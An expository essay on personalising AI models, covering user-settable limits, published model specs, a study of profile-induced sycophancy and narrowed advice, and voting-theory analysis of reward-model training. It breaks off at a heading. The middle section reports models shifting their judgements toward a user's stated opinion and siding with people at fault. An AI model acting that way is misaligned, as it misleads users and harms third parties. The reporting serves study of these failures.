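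Private data need a different kind of rule, because the right to object belongs to one identifiable person. Ann may allow the model to show Ben her records, but Ben can't give that permission for her. This rule is hard to apply in practice because the model usually has only Ben's word that Ann agreed.

Paternalistic objections concern the user's own good, such as the worry that Ann will never improve if she hears only mild feedback. For adults, such objections seem to justify a default and perhaps a warning, but minors are usually an exception. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17 because teenagers have different developmental needs. These rules are fixed and paternalistic, but OpenAI can justify them by age, without relying on anyone's opinion of what a particular teenager wants to read.

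The hardest boundary to draw is between harm and mere disapproval, because people who disapprove of something usually say that it does harm. It helps to ask whether the objector would be worse off even if they never found out about the answer. The victims of a bomb would be worse off, and so would Ann if an insurer quietly read her records and raised her premium. Prude would not be if he is troubled only by the thought of Lewd enjoying the novel. If he instead fears what Lewd will do after reading it, he is claiming harm and needs some evidence that the book makes people behave badly.

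### Limits in layers

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, start from the other end, with who sets each limit. They define personalised alignment as adapting a model's outputs to an individual, so that the probability of each next word depends on the user as well as on the preceding words. They then propose three tiers:

- The law sets the outer limit. No one may personalise a model to produce child abuse material or incite genocide.
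- Within the law, each organisation sets its own limits on behaviour that is risky or that people disagree about. One developer may allow a model with far-right or far-left values, while another permits only centrist ones.
- Users control what remains, such as style, reading level and what the model remembers about them.

A lower tier can't override a higher one, so a user can't turn on something the organisation forbids, and an organisation can't permit something the law forbids.

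The scheme specifies who makes the final decision, but it does not show whether they made it well. A legal limit can rest on the same distaste that Prude feels, as the bans on *Lady Chatterley's Lover* did. Organisations, in the middle tier, have even more freedom. Kirk and colleagues accept that they may base their limits on business ethics, community norms, strategic priorities or the wish for profit, and disapproval can influence any of these. Users who dislike one company's limits can try another's model, but this protects them only if a comparable model with different limits exists. Kirk and colleagues call the choice of bounds "inherently a normative decision" and leave open who should make it.

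Gârbacea instead decides what users may set by looking at its effects, and calls this bounded personalisation. Users may freely set behaviour whose effects are mainly internal, including tone, length, format and technical level. Personalisation requires safeguards when it involves value-laden topics, emotionally charged contexts or vulnerable users. These safeguards include telling people what the system has inferred about them and letting them correct it. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and limits on content that harms third parties must stay the same for everyone.

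This is closer to the sorting by grounds, but accuracy and tone can each affect only the user or other people as well. If Ann asks for a cheerful horoscope and nobody else sees it, the inaccuracy affects only her, yet Gârbacea treats accuracy as having external effects. A fixed rule on accuracy for private reading needs either a paternalistic argument or evidence that false beliefs spread. Tone can affect others too, as when a fraudster asks for a letter that sounds like a worried grandchild. Most of the real disputes probably fall in the category that needs safeguards, for which Gârbacea gives a procedure but no dividing line.

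Gârbacea also responds to the objection that nobody can audit or regulate a model that behaves differently for every user, arguing that the fixed core still gives everyone a shared standard. This answers the objection for the core itself, but an auditor also has to check that no combination of settings weakens the core. Twenty settings that can each be on or off have more than a million combinations, so the auditor can only test a sample.

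Manipulation is a more serious worry. A system that knows someone's values and weaknesses can choose the arguments most likely to persuade them, and could gradually shift their preferences to suit its owner. Gârbacea answers that a single averaged model also influences people, by making them more alike, and cites a finding that extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This shows that averaging has drawbacks, but it is a weak defence of detailed profiles, because an averaged model has no record of which users are lonely or in debt.

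Privacy rules must cover inference as well as disclosure. Gârbacea notes that a system can predict political views, health conditions or sexual orientation from apparently innocent preferences about style and content. Someone who sets a reading level has not agreed to such predictions. Gârbacea would let users view, correct and delete what the system has learned, and would give settings they chose themselves priority over inferred ones. Kirk and colleagues are also concerned about inferred preferences, because a model that adapts to what people do may not give them what they would endorse on reflection.

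To counter filter bubbles, in which people encounter only views they already hold, Gârbacea proposes satisfying users' preferences subject to a minimum diversity of viewpoints. Imposing this minimum on unwilling adults for their own good would be paternalistic. It is easier to defend as a default that users can change, since Gârbacea points out that many would rather not be stuck in a bubble. Fixing the minimum for everyone needs a further argument, such as that democratic debate depends on some shared information.

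### What developers publish

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out intended behaviour in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), from March, describes an order of authority among instructions from OpenAI, from the companies that build applications on its models (which it calls developers) and from users. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. Three levels matter most to users:

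| Level | Examples | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | no help with making a bomb | neither users nor app builders can change them |
| User-level defaults | truthfulness, objectivity | only by explicit instruction |
| Guideline-level defaults | tone, style | by instruction, or implicitly from context |

Defaults are meant for people who have expressed no preference. OpenAI conceded in an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025) that defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

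Unlike Gârbacea, OpenAI lets a user override truthfulness by explicitly asking. This seems more practical, since a novelist may need a character who argues that the Earth is flat. Requiring an explicit request also keeps the change visible. OpenAI requires one because, in its view, a model's factual stance shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", whereas it is harmless for a model to become chattier with a chatty user.

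OpenAI also tries not to let mere disapproval restrict what users can ask for. In one of its examples, someone asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks OpenAI's rules if it first demands an ethical justification. Tobacco kills customers, so people can object to the plan on grounds other than disapproval, but the harm comes through a legal business and the customers' own decisions. OpenAI argues that training models to obey only instructions it thought good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale.

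Public disapproval can still influence what users are allowed to set. One of OpenAI's three stated goals for the Spec is to keep the company's "license to operate". A company has to care about this, but enough public outrage could threaten that license even when an answer has hurt nobody.

A user's freedom also depends on the app. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. A school's writing app could therefore give Ann candid feedback no matter what she asks for. She would then have a choice only if she could use another app. OpenAI has promised never to use its own hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in products it runs itself, such as ChatGPT, but this promise doesn't cover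 other developers' apps.

The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is grouped around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. The revision drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds a part on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, so the March account is probably still a good guide to the levels. He complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once. Such examples give developers little help with a request that harms no one but exposes somebody's private life, which is where they most need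 to know which reason counts.

Anthropic calls the equivalent document for its model Claude a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a detailed account of Claude's intended values and behaviour, with a thorough explanation of the reasons for them. Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training but warns that Claude's outputs may not always match it. OpenAI similarly admits that training can lag behind the Spec or teach something inconsistent with it. A published list of what users can change is therefore evidence of what a company intends, but an auditor still has to test the settings. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found that leading developers around the world now publish documents like the Spec and the constitution, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

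The public has some influence on OpenAI's Spec. Any employee can propose changes, which a group drawn from across the company must approve, and OpenAI credits many past changes to feedback forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Its account gives no figures for what people asked for, or for how often they wanted to restrict answers for others that they would accept for themselves. To measure this, a survey would have to ask each person whether they would accept an answer for themselves, whether they would accept the same answer for a stranger, and what they feared would happen if the stranger read it. Someone who wants the answer blocked for a stranger but cannot say whom it would harm is probably expressing disapproval.

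### When a setting affects more than it should

All these schemes assume that a setting for tone changes only the tone. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested a similar assumption on 13 models and 3,000 cases in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). Each model answered under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a profile, with memories retrieved from earlier conversations, and with both. Each profile listed ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference. The memories were related to the question but useless for answering it.

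They measured three effects:

- Irrelevant personalisation: whether the model brought up personal details in answers that didn't depend on who was asking.
- Narrowing: what share of the options that would be useful to a person the model actually mentioned. This test combined 50 invented people with 100 requests for advice.
- Sycophancy: how far the model's judgement moved towards the user's own opinion.

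The table gives scores without and with a profile for four of the models. On each measure, 100 is the best possible score and a lower score means a larger change in behaviour.

| Model | Avoiding irrelevant details | Useful options mentioned | Resisting sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 → 97.3 | 86.5 → 46.9 | 99.5 → 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 → 86.3 | 87.4 → 34.2 | 76.2 → 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 26.5 | 86.2 → 40.1 | 49.0 → 1.2 |
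| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 → 10.7 | 71.3 → 37.0 | 55.1 → 0.9 |

Eleven of the 13 models lost more than half their resistance to sycophancy when given a profile. Wang and colleagues report average declines across the models of 45.9% for irrelevant details, 41.7% for useful options and 61.7% for sycophancy.

Some of the irrelevant details are just silly. One model explained gross domestic product to a retired police officer by comparing it to crime statistics. Another, asked what liquidity means in finance, began with condolences for the user's grandparent because the profile mentioned an inheritance. The other two effects matter more because users can't easily notice that the model left out an option or would have given someone else a different verdict.

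The clearest evidence is that reversing a user's stated preference from A to B moved the model's response to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases. The profile lowered the sycophancy score by an average of 2.08 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.56 for memories. The problem wasn't confined to particular kinds of user. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and repeated them with 20 different profiles. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the profiles had the same effect.

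The averages overstate the harm in some respects. A model without a profile has no personal details to misuse, so its near-perfect score on irrelevant details is almost guaranteed. The sycophancy score compares each answer with a general one, and some users may want an answer that differs from it. Another language model did the scoring, although six people who checked 102 of the records agreed with it 84% to 90% of the time. The memories were invented to elicit these failures, so the rates in ordinary use could be much lower. The reversals are still a problem, because a balanced assessment of A and B shouldn't depend on which one the reader already likes.

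These effects can reach people outside the conversation who never agreed to the user's settings, such as the other party in a quarrel. Part of the test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had judged the poster clearly at fault, Gemini 2.5 Flash took the poster's side 67.5% of the time without a profile, and adding a profile raised that rate by 19.5 percentage points.

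As a simple remedy, Wang and colleagues also had the model consider whether it needed the personal information before answering. With both a profile and memories, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0. But GPT-5.4-mini's share of useful options rose only from 39.1 to 45.4, far below the 86.5 it reached with no user information. This check seems to stop a model from mentioning a profile more reliably than it stops the profile from influencing the answer.

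### One request from start to finish

Suppose Ben has set his assistant to be blunt, and it remembers past conversations. He asks for a speech that makes fun of his colleague Ann at her leaving party. Earlier he told the assistant that she once took medical leave and that he thinks her work is overrated.

The first question is who the answer affects. If Ben had asked the assistant to mock him, the request would affect only him, and OpenAI's rules would generally allow it. Here Ann and her colleagues will hear the answer, so Ben's settings alone can't determine it.

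The assistant should next consider harm to Ann. Jokes at a friendly party do little damage, and she can answer back. If Ben planned to post false claims about her where her clients would read them, the assistant should refuse, whatever his settings. Ann's medical leave is private, so the assistant should not mention it unless she has agreed. Ben's assurance that she won't mind is weak evidence, and the speech loses little if it omits the medical leave.

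Ben may also embarrass himself, which justifies a short warning, but the decision is then his. The developer should give no weight to the distaste of people who find such speeches vulgar, because they have no claim over what Ben writes. The company that runs Ben's workplace app might still forbid mocking speeches, in which case he would have to write this one elsewhere. Otherwise, the model writes the speech as bluntly as Ben likes, without mentioning Ann's health.

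A month later, Ben's manager asks him to assess a proposal that Ann wrote before she left, and he passes the job to the assistant. The assistant may follow his preference for bluntness in its wording. But his opinion of Ann's work is still in memory and could affect the verdict. The developer can test for this by running the request with the stored opinion, without it, and with the opposite opinion. If the verdict changes, the assistant should not use that memory when it assesses other people's work.

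## Training one reward on many people's comparisons

Ben can set how bluntly his assistant writes, but its fixed rules and defaults are the same for every user. Under idealised conditions, training this shared behaviour with one reward model resolves annotators' disagreements by Borda count.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Take one prompt. Let D be the distribution from which the developer draws candidate answers, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, with ties counting as half. The Borda score of y is its average win rate against a random candidate:

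Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ z)], with z drawn from D.

Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any score, whatever the other answers get. The logistic loss then becomes

L(r) = −E[P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))], with y and z both drawn from D.

Halpern and colleagues prove the result by asking how the loss changes when one score, r(y), rises slightly:

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

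At the minimum this is zero for every answer, which gives the first-order condition

E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = Borda(y).

The left side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for y against a random candidate, and the right side is the actual rate. Let f(t) be the predicted win rate of an answer with score t. All answers face the same mix of candidates, so the same function f applies to each, and f rises with t. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

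If annotators from the 30/45/25 population compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores of answers 1, 2 and 3 are about −0.20, 0.27 and −0.07.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first answer | Share the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 55% | 38% |
| 2 against 3 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 against 1 | 70% | 53% |

Answer 2 actually wins 45% and 75% of its comparisons, but the model predicts 62% and 58%. Both pairs of numbers average 60%, but each prediction is off by about 17 points, and the first wrongly gives Answer 2 a majority.

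Ernst Zermelo found the first-order condition in 1929 while studying tournament results, and Anderson and colleagues proved the link with Borda in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. It has none if, for example, everyone prefers one answer to all the others, because raising that answer's score always lowers the loss. A finite minimum exists if a chain of answers leads from any answer to any other, with at least one annotator preferring each answer in the chain to the next. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* found such chains in 1,320 of the 1,399 preference profiles in OpenAI's CoVal dataset. Developers can also add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a finite minimum. Siththaranjan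 and colleagues prove that the scores still rank answers in Borda order under this penalty when all pairs are equally likely to be compared.

In practice, reward models are neural networks, in which changing one answer's score also changes the scores of others. They therefore only approximate the Borda count, and can even score one answer above another that everyone prefers to it.

The trained policy doesn't have to give the Borda winner most often. Training only rescales the old probabilities, so a popular answer can stay rare if the model hardly ever gave it before. The same is true of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO also breaks two conditions that the standard probabilistic version of Borda satisfies. Adding an annotator who ranks an answer first should never make that answer less likely, and adding one who ranks it last should never make it more likely. It is therefore fair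 to call DPO's ranking "Borda", but not its probabilities.

Whether Borda is a good rule for shared behaviour depends on the question. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people put blue first. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Borda rewards broadly acceptable answers, and critics object that this favours bland ones. Broad acceptability seems a sensible aim for a default tone, but on a political question it may favour an evasive answer.

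### How the choice of candidates affects the winner

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with. The table shows the scores in the 30/45/25 population for three mixes of candidate answers. A comparison of an answer with itself counts as 50%.

| Candidates drawn | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| each answer equally often | 45.0% | 56.7% | 48.3% |
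| 90% answer 1, 5% each of the others | 49.3% | 46.8% | 66.8% |
| 90% answer 2, 5% each of the others | 53.5% | 51.0% | 28.5% |

Each answer wins once, although no annotator has changed their mind. A language model usually generates the candidates, so how often it produces each answer affects which one wins. If it nearly always produces answer 1, the highest reward goes to whichever answer does best against answer 1.

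The proof also requires every answer to be compared with the same mix of other answers. Stanford's chapter on aggregation warns that annotation systems may show people too many long or controversial answers, or use different annotators for different pairs. If some answers are mostly compared with weak answers and others with strong ones, no single function f connects win rates to scores, and training may not match any familiar voting rule. A developer who wants to publish the voting rule therefore also has to publish how the candidate answers were chosen.

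### Majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent systems replace the votes on each pair of responses with the majority's choice before training, treating the minority's votes as noise.

The derivation still works when P(y ≻ z) is instead 1 if most annotators prefer y and 0 if most prefer z. Its average is then the share of answers that y beats in a majority vote. Ranking answers by how many majority contests they win is Copeland's rule. In the colour example, blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2, so Copeland's rule picks blue, while Borda picks red.

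In the 30/45/25 population, each answer wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same score and training doesn't change their relative frequencies. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Copeland winners are often not unique. It also compares all training with reward models to finding a Copeland winner, which is correct for majority labels but not for raw votes.

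Majority labels discard the size of the majority, so a 51 to 49 split looks the same as 99 to 1. When 55% of annotators prefer one of two answers, training on the raw votes gives the preferred answer a lead of 0.2 points. With majority labels, the best-fitting lead would be infinite without a penalty on large scores. Majority labeling seems to clean up the data, but it can make the model much more one-sided.

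*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that training respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. But the majority on each pair is then just that evaluator's choice, so if opinion splits 55 to 45 on many similar pairs, the minority's view will decide about 45% of them.

### Near-copies and Arrow's independence condition

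Borda and Copeland both avoid Arrow's impossibility by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. For a language model, the most awkward consequence is that adding near-copies of an answer can change how the original answers rank against each other.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. With only these two answers, A wins. Suppose a third answer, B2, is a paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B. Out of every 100 annotators, 60 then rank the answers A, B, B2 and 40 rank them B, B2, A. Under a Borda count, with two points for first place and one for second, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and B2 gets 40, so B wins. A reward model fitted to the pairwise comparisons in these rankings scores B about 0.3 points above A, which implies that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

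The result depends on where people rank B2. If everyone ranked it last, A would beat B by 160 points to 140, even though nobody had changed their preference between A and B.

Stanford's chapter describes a weaker condition that Borda does satisfy. If each person keeps A and B in the same order, with the same number of answers in between, the winner can't switch from one to the other. In effect, Borda treats the number of answers between A and B as evidence of how strongly someone prefers one to the other. That makes some sense if the answers are spread evenly over the possibilities, but here the answer in between is a paraphrase, which is poor evidence of a stronger preference.

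Near-copies are common because a language model often gives the same few answers in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of wordings reflects how the developer sampled and filtered the answers as much as it reflects what people prefer. Someone who understood this could also add copies on purpose.

Copying one answer can benefit a different one. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give a case in which a beats b in 64% of comparisons, b beats c in 64% and c beats a in 55%. Ranking by average win rate puts a first. Adding an exact copy of c puts b first, because b does well against c and is now compared with it twice as often. Majority labels don't fully solve the problem, because if majorities form a cycle, copying an answer gives an extra win to whichever answer beats it.

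### Giving less weight to crowded answers

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how unusual it is. They represent answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. The weight w(y) is the share of the space closer to y than to any other candidate answer. Each comparison of y with z has weight w(y) · w(z) in the loss, and a penalty on large scores uses the same weights. The resulting reward ranks answers by their weighted win rate.

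For points at three corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth point at (0.9, 1), close to the third, lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The new point gets 0.395 and the third point gets 0.025. When c is copied, the copies share the weight that c had alone, and a wins again.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate copies: adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes the learned rewards as little as you like. They also tested it on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, romance had the highest average reward before they added near-copies, and art did afterwards. With the weights, the averages hardly changed.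 The test shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often.

Their guarantee assumes that people are nearly indifferent between near-copies. In the example, everyone prefers B to B2. If A has a weight of 1/2 and B and B2 have 1/4 each, the weighted win rates are 0.55 for A and 0.575 for B, so B still wins. Without weights, B overtakes A once more than 80% of annotators choose B over B2. With these weights, the threshold is 90%. The weights therefore help, but not when people agree on a trivial difference, as they might well if B2 is B with a typo.

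The method also relies on a good measure of similarity. Two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" may lie close together in the space, and the method would then weight opposite advice as if it were duplicated. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the method replaces the problem of detecting duplicates with that of "specifying when responses count as close".

The theory also assumes many comparisons of each pair of answers, but in practice an answer may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers and comparing the groups. This would give more data on each group, but the developer would again have to decide which answers belong together.

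### How comparisons hide strong preferences

Even with a perfect set of candidates, comparisons contain little information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. Training on users' choices teaches the assistant to leave out the grant, which slightly improves its answers for most users and badly harms those who need the money.

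To put numbers on such a case, let answer y omit the grant and let its rival mention it. Suppose 80% of users prefer y by 1 point and 20% prefer the rival by 8. The points are the units of the Bradley–Terry formula, so someone with a lead of 8 chooses the better answer almost always. The share of comparisons that y wins is

0.8 × σ(1) + 0.2 × σ(−8) ≈ 0.585.

However, the average difference in welfare is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 8 = −0.8, so the rival is better on average. Training favours y because strong preferences have only a limited effect on votes. Someone who cares eight times as much chooses their favourite 100% of the time instead of 73%.

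More data of the same kind would not help. If every user preferred y by 0.34 points, y would also win 58.5% of comparisons, but it would then be better on average. The two populations produce the same data, so no algorithm can be right about both. Procaccia and colleagues prove that an algorithm's error about average rewards can be arbitrarily large, even with only two types of people and two answers.

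Even without noise in people's choices, comparisons may not show which answer has the higher average value. In a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, people always choose the answer they prefer. Everyone values answer a at 0, while half value answer b at 3 and the other half at −1, so b has the higher average. If the two values for b are 1 and −3 instead, a has the higher average, but the votes split evenly in both cases.

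Nor is this only a problem of majorities outvoting minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct three answers for which the majority agrees with average welfare on every pair, and Borda still picks the wrong one:

| Answer | Value to people | Average value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

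Answer a beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so Copeland's rule would choose it. It is also worth more than twice as much as b on average. But b beats c by 90 to 10, which is enough to give b the highest reward.

Training does rank answers by average welfare if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same pattern for each answer. This may be true when tired annotators make random mistakes, but it isn't true in the Pell Grant example, where people disagree about one particular kind of answer.

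All of this takes average welfare as the goal, which requires comparing one person's points with another's. But the points here measure how consistently someone chooses. A careful annotator with a mild preference may choose as consistently as one with a strong preference, so even perfect knowledge of the points might not reveal who cares more. Whether or not average welfare is the right goal, a developer who reads a reward as average benefit to users is making a mistake.

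### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. In the grant example it is the user's income. It can also be the annotator's identity or mood, or the instructions the annotator received.

They tested the last of these on a public dataset in which annotators judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In the original data, a reward model could often predict the standard from the prompt, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into misbehaving.

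| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| both kinds, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on mixed labels scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, which suggests that averaging can give a very helpful answer the higher score even when it is harmful.

One remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. Ordinary comparisons contain some evidence about this range. If an answer wins about half the time against both weak and strong rivals, people probably disagree about it. In one version, the observed text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% for a mixture of the two. A developer could use such a drop as a warning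 that a single score is hiding disagreement.

The method can also make a model more cautious. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, another version scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of cases, down from 32.1%, while helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%. This caution suits dangerous requests, but applying it to every topic would give a near-veto to whoever dislikes an answer most, including people like Prude who merely disapprove.

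### What a second question can reveal

Asking each person the same comparison twice helps to distinguish a weak preference that everyone shares from strong disagreement. In both populations, y wins 58.5% of comparisons. In the one where everyone prefers y by 0.34 points, 51% of people will give the same answer both times. In the one with the 80 to 20 split, 69% will, because the minority almost never changes its answer.

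This shows that people differ, but not which answer is better on average. In the divided population, that depends on whether the minority prefers the rival by more than 4 points. People with a 4-point preference choose against it 1.8% of the time, and people with an 8-point preference do so 0.03% of the time. Telling them apart would take dozens of repetitions per person, and people remember their earlier answers. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions a developer needs to rank models by average utility, but it assumes that the repeated answers are independent.

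Stronger results need assumptions about how preferences relate to each other. Halpern and colleagues report that if each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the whole distribution of preferences. The two comparisons can involve different pairs, but the developer needs to know that the same person made both. Storing an anonymous identifier with each label would therefore make existing data more useful.

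Asking people to pick the best of three answers also reveals more than pairwise votes do. Suppose half of one group ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pairwise vote is tied in both groups, but when people pick the best of all three, nobody in the first group picks B and nobody in the second picks A. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the same pattern to show that, among rules that give points for each place in a ranking, Borda is essentially the only one a developer can compute from pairwise vote shares. A developer can also compute Copeland from those shares, but not plurality, because the shares don't show how many people ranked each answer first.

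Other signals are easier to collect. The time someone takes to choose may reflect how strongly they feel, but it may also depend on how long the answers were. A "no preference" button would also help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that a forced choice can hide indifference, so a split vote may come from lasting differences between people, from people who didn't care, or from both.

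*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) divides users into types and shows that a single policy does best when it follows the average reward across types. Even minimal information about annotators helps somewhat, and full feedback from every type lets a method learn the best policy eventually. But the paper also proves that no method that trains the policy directly on such feedback can both reach the best policy and use the data efficiently.

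### Majority labels in a study of 1,095 raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when developers keep or remove disagreement among raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each on a five-point scale for five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs, with about three raters per pair. The raters disagreed in 85% of cases.

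The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' new answers. The table shows the average change from the same models' scores before this training.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| keep every rating | −0.242 |
| average the ratings | −0.229 |
| use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
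| use the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| use only pairs on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority labels did, and majority labels were barely better than asking one person. Part of the 53% difference could be due to the amount of data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 pairs. Using only the pairs with full agreement probably did poorly for the same reason, because the raters agreed on only about 15% of pairs. But averaging also leaves one label per pair, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating, which is the study's best evidence that majority voting removes useful information.

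The reduction also grew with the number of points on the scale, from 0.198 with two (agree or disagree) to 0.225 with three and 0.242 with five. This fits the idea that knowing how strongly people feel is useful for training a reward model, although the two-point version also left out neutral ratings.

The study doesn't directly compare Borda with Copeland, because its raters judged answers one at a time instead of choosing between two. It also uses another language model to score toxicity, and doesn't measure whether the raters got the behaviour they wanted. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, so people would not all see a larger reduction in toxicity as an equal improvement. Ali and colleagues add that their sample had too few conservatives, older people and members of gender minorities. A developer who pools all the ratings from such a sample keeps the disagreement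 among participants but gives no weight to people who were not asked.

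## Checking whether a unanimous preference survives training

Sen's theorem shows that individual rights can conflict with unanimity, but training can violate unanimity even when no one is given such rights. This is surprising because training approximates the Borda count, which always respects unanimity.

Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B. Anyone who prefers B to some third answer also prefers A to that answer, so A wins at least as often as B against every other candidate. A also wins every direct comparison with B. A's average win rate is therefore higher than B's, by at least half the probability that a random candidate is A or B. A reward model that can give each answer any score ranks answers by average win rate, which is the Borda order, so it respects unanimity.

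Real reward models don't have this freedom, because their scores all depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues explain that the loss on each comparison falls when the preferred answer scores higher, and keeps falling as the gap grows. Training may therefore reduce the total loss by widening an already large gap on one pair while ranking another pair in the wrong order.

### One annotator and three answers

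The simplest reward with shared parameters is linear. A language model turns each answer into a list of numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The developer keeps the features fixed and trains only the weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* how this can go wrong with a single annotator. To put numbers on their example, suppose the two features measure detail and clarity relative to answer B, and the annotator gives detail a weight of 0.5 and clarity a weight of 1. Answer A is much more detailed than B. Answer B2, a variant of B, is slightly clearer and slightly less detailed than B.

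| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Annotator's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer minimises the usual logistic loss but requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1. The best weights are then about 0.998 for detail and 0.055 for clarity, which puts B above B2, against the annotator's preference. The annotator's weights, rescaled to meet the same requirement, rank all three pairs correctly but have a higher loss (1.68 against 1.34). Two of the three comparisons involve A, which stands out for its detail, so a heavy weight on detail puts A far ahead in both. The third comparison is between two nearly identical answers, so getting it wrong adds little to the loss.

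Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Without it, the developer could multiply this annotator's weights by a large number and bring the loss close to zero. With several annotators, no explicit limit is necessary because their disagreements have a similar effect. A large gap between two scores greatly increases the loss whenever some annotators prefer the lower-scoring answer.

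### The theorem for linear rewards

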